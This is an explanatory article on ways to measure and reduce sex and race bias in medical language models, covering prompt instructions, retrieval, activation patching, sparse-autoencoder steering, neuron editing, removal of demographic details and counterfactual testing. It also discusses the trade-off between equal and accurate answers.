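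Combining the two kinds of instruction doesn't reliably help. In Benkirane and colleagues' tests, the combination raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 1.7 points for male patients and lowered it by 0.5 points for female patients. A hospital would have to test its prompt on the model it plans to use, since the same sentence can improve one model's answers and worsen another's.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests open models with prompts that all include an instruction to judge clinical severity alone and ignore race, language, insurance and housing. Any shift in the ratings therefore occurs despite the instruction. That is useful to measure, but showing how much the instruction helped would take a second set of prompts without it.

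### Retrieval of guidelines

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. It could correct an obsolete rule, such as the race multiplier for kidney function, if it finds the current guideline, but it could also find one of the many old pages that still recommend the multiplier. In the heart valve study by Roeschl and colleagues, guidelines helped most models much more when the prompt included a short summary of the patient instead of the original reports, which suggests that the rest of the prompt matters as well.

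In *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested retrieval from research abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia. They asked each question in several versions that named different races or genders. On one set of exam questions, the documents retrieved for different versions overlapped by only about 70%. The model can therefore be given different documents to answer from depending on the patient's race or gender.

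They then had the system answer all the versions of a question and take the most common answer. For an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this reduced the largest accuracy gap between groups from 13 points to 7. A vote across all the versions would leave no gap, because every group would get the same answer, but some of their votes may have covered only race or only gender. Voting also raised accuracy from 18.7% to 22.9%, though random guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions. Because the system did worse than guessing, its smaller gap is weak evidence of how retrieval would affect a competent one.

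### Editing a model's internal representations

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for the ones that represent a patient's sex or race and change them. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, using a method called activation patching. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token in each of its layers. To change the sex of an invented patient, the researchers

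1. ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male" at one layer
2. asked the model to describe a patient with, say, multiple sclerosis
3. replaced the activations for the last part of the disease's name, at the same layer, with the saved ones
4. let the model finish its description.

They repeated this for different layers and tokens to find where a patch had most effect. Their measure was

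rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* is the probability after it. If the patch raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94 = 0.5, so the patch has closed half the distance to certainty.

For sex, the effect was concentrated in layer 18, a middle layer, at the end of the disease's name. Copying the activations at double strength made every invented patient male, while copying them at their original strength was not enough. The text stayed fluent, and in the researchers' example the rest of the description changed little. Activations taken from the word "prostate" also worked. They changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar jobs, which suggests the model uses much the same representation of sex in medicine and elsewhere.

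Race was spread across more layers, with an early layer and several middle ones all affecting it. Patching a single layer changed the patient's race less reliably, but patching several neighbouring layers together worked better.

None of this made the invented patients more realistic. The share of OLMo's multiple sclerosis patients who were female fell from 94% to zero with the patch, while the real figure in the United States is about 76%. Applying the patch to a random 19% of requests would give roughly the right mix, but anyone who knows the real figure could specify each patient's sex in the prompt instead.

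Patching is more useful for measuring bias. Ahsan and colleagues took hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety, replaced the words that revealed their sex, and patched in "male" or "female". OLMo predicted a risk of depression 3.5 points more often for female patients than for male patients. In a similar experiment on race, the gap between Black and white patients was 8.25 points, with Black patients predicted to be at risk more often, though the gap varied considerably with the wording of the question. When the prompt stated the group instead, the gaps were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 points for race. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the gap between the sexes is not necessarily an error.

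The researchers also tested patching on diagnosis, using one case for sex and another for race. Patching in a different sex moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places in the model's list, and patching in a different race moved it by 0.08. Both shifts were statistically significant, but two cases can't show how patching affects diagnosis in general.

### Later attempts at editing

Two members of the same team tried another method in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can label. In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to cocaine, gunshot wounds or imprisonment. Strengthening it raised the rate of predictions that a patient might become belligerent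 by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the feature for white patients had little effect.

Switching off the feature for Black patients reduced their share of the invented cases. An instruction to avoid stereotypes helped less.

| Condition | Share of Black patients originally | With the instruction | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
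| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The right target is the real share of patients, but the paper treats a lower share as better. On more realistic tasks, such as looking for signs of a disease in hospital notes, the edits had little effect. Switching off all the race features the researchers had identified changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. The researchers suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks. If so, removing one would damage the other. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of five tasks but overcorrected in the fifth.

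Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, edited individual units, called neurons, in three other open models. They asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect clues in hospital notes, such as a language or country of origin. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. For each model's most common kind of mistake, they then reversed the neurons most closely tied to the wrong label. This corrected about 80% of these mistakes in Llama and all 27 in Qwen 2.5. An edit four times as strong left Qwen without a usable answer in 63% of cases.

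Every patient in the test is a white person whom the model has called Asian, so reversing the neurons for "Asian" is bound to help. A fairer test would also include Asian patients whom the model had labelled correctly. Hu and colleagues did not test diagnosis or treatment. They conclude that editing a few neurons can't control a bias spread across many.

### Removing demographic details

In Young and Matthews' study, removing name, age and sex brought the net gap close to zero for every model. That result was almost guaranteed, because removing these details made the two prompts in each pair identical. But real notes for men and women, or for Black and white patients, differ in many other ways, even without words that obviously indicate sex or race.

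Only 4.3% of the hospital notes used for the SAE study mentioned the patient's race. Yet for a randomly chosen Black patient and white patient, the single feature for Black patients was stronger in the Black patient's notes 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing. A request for an interpreter or a mention of recent immigration can also reveal a patient's background. Deleting every such clue would remove facts a doctor needs, including that the patient needs an interpreter.

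Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added 32 indirect details about patients to emergency cases, each in a positive and a negative form. The models tended to change their severity ratings when certain words appeared, whether the detail was positive or negative. Some apparent prejudice may therefore be a reaction to any extra detail. Stopping a model from naming the patient's group doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that models assigned a sex to patients less often when they could decline to, but differences in their diagnoses remained.

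Removing details can also make advice worse. Young and Matthews measured agreement with the hospital's ratings using a version of Cohen's kappa. Removing details lowered agreement from 0.60 to 0.58 for Gemini, from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek, and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron. Some of the drop may come from removing age, which matters in an emergency. The hospital's ratings may also be biased, so lower agreement does not always mean worse advice.

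The study also excluded 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate problems, from the paired tests because changing the patient's sex made no sense. Deleting the patient's sex would do the most harm in these cases. A model that isn't told a patient with abdominal pain is a woman may fail to suggest a pregnancy test. Ancestry can also matter when no genetic test is available for a variant that affects how a patient responds to a drug.

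### Equal answers and accurate answers

Even a method that perfectly equalized a model's answers for women and men would sometimes make them wrong. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have the same symptoms, and 100 of them have multiple sclerosis. If 76% of those 100 are women, as among US patients with the disease, the risk is 7.6% for women and 2.4% for men. A clinic that scans anyone whose risk is at least 6% would scan the women but not the men.

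| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have multiple sclerosis | 76 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 |
| Accurate answer | 7.6%, scan | 2.4%, no scan |
| Equal answer | 5%, no scan | 5%, no scan |

The equal answer is right on average and would pass any test with counterfactual pairs. But with that answer, all 76 women with the disease miss a scan they should have under the clinic's own rule. The accurate answers would fail the test and leave 24 men undiagnosed. The clinic could find all 100 cases by lowering its threshold to 2% and scanning everyone, but this would take 1,000 more scans than the accurate answers require.

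Whoever designs a test has to decide, for each question, whether the patient's demographic group should matter. It shouldn't affect whether a man who hurt his back lifting a box needs a mental health assessment, so the answer should be the same for every group. The risk of multiple sclerosis does differ between groups, so answers about it should match the real risk in each one. Similarly, the SAE study tries to remove race only from tasks where it is irrelevant.

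A model can also look accurate for each group and still treat individuals unequally. Among patients DeepSeek rated equally urgent, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 points of each other. But DeepSeek more often rated a patient as less urgent when the record described a woman, which a check of those admission rates alone would miss.

### Testing before and after release

Since no method works for every model, Young and Matthews recommend testing each system with counterfactual pairs before a hospital uses it, and testing each type of complaint separately. In chest pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10, a much larger imbalance than its overall average. Young and Matthews also recommend continuing to test after release, recording how each AI rating compares with the final human one, and requiring a clinician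 to approve any rating in the two most urgent categories.

Larger sets of test cases make bias easier to find. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built about 69,000 items that differ only in the patient's pronouns and the symptoms included. They compared the wording of GPT-4.1's reasoning across pronouns to find cases where it shifted. A change in wording may be harmless, so a doctor still has to read the flagged cases.

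Young and Matthews say their proposals are consistent with the FDA's principles for machine learning in medical devices and with US disclosure rules for health software, but they name no rule that requires tests with counterfactual pairs.
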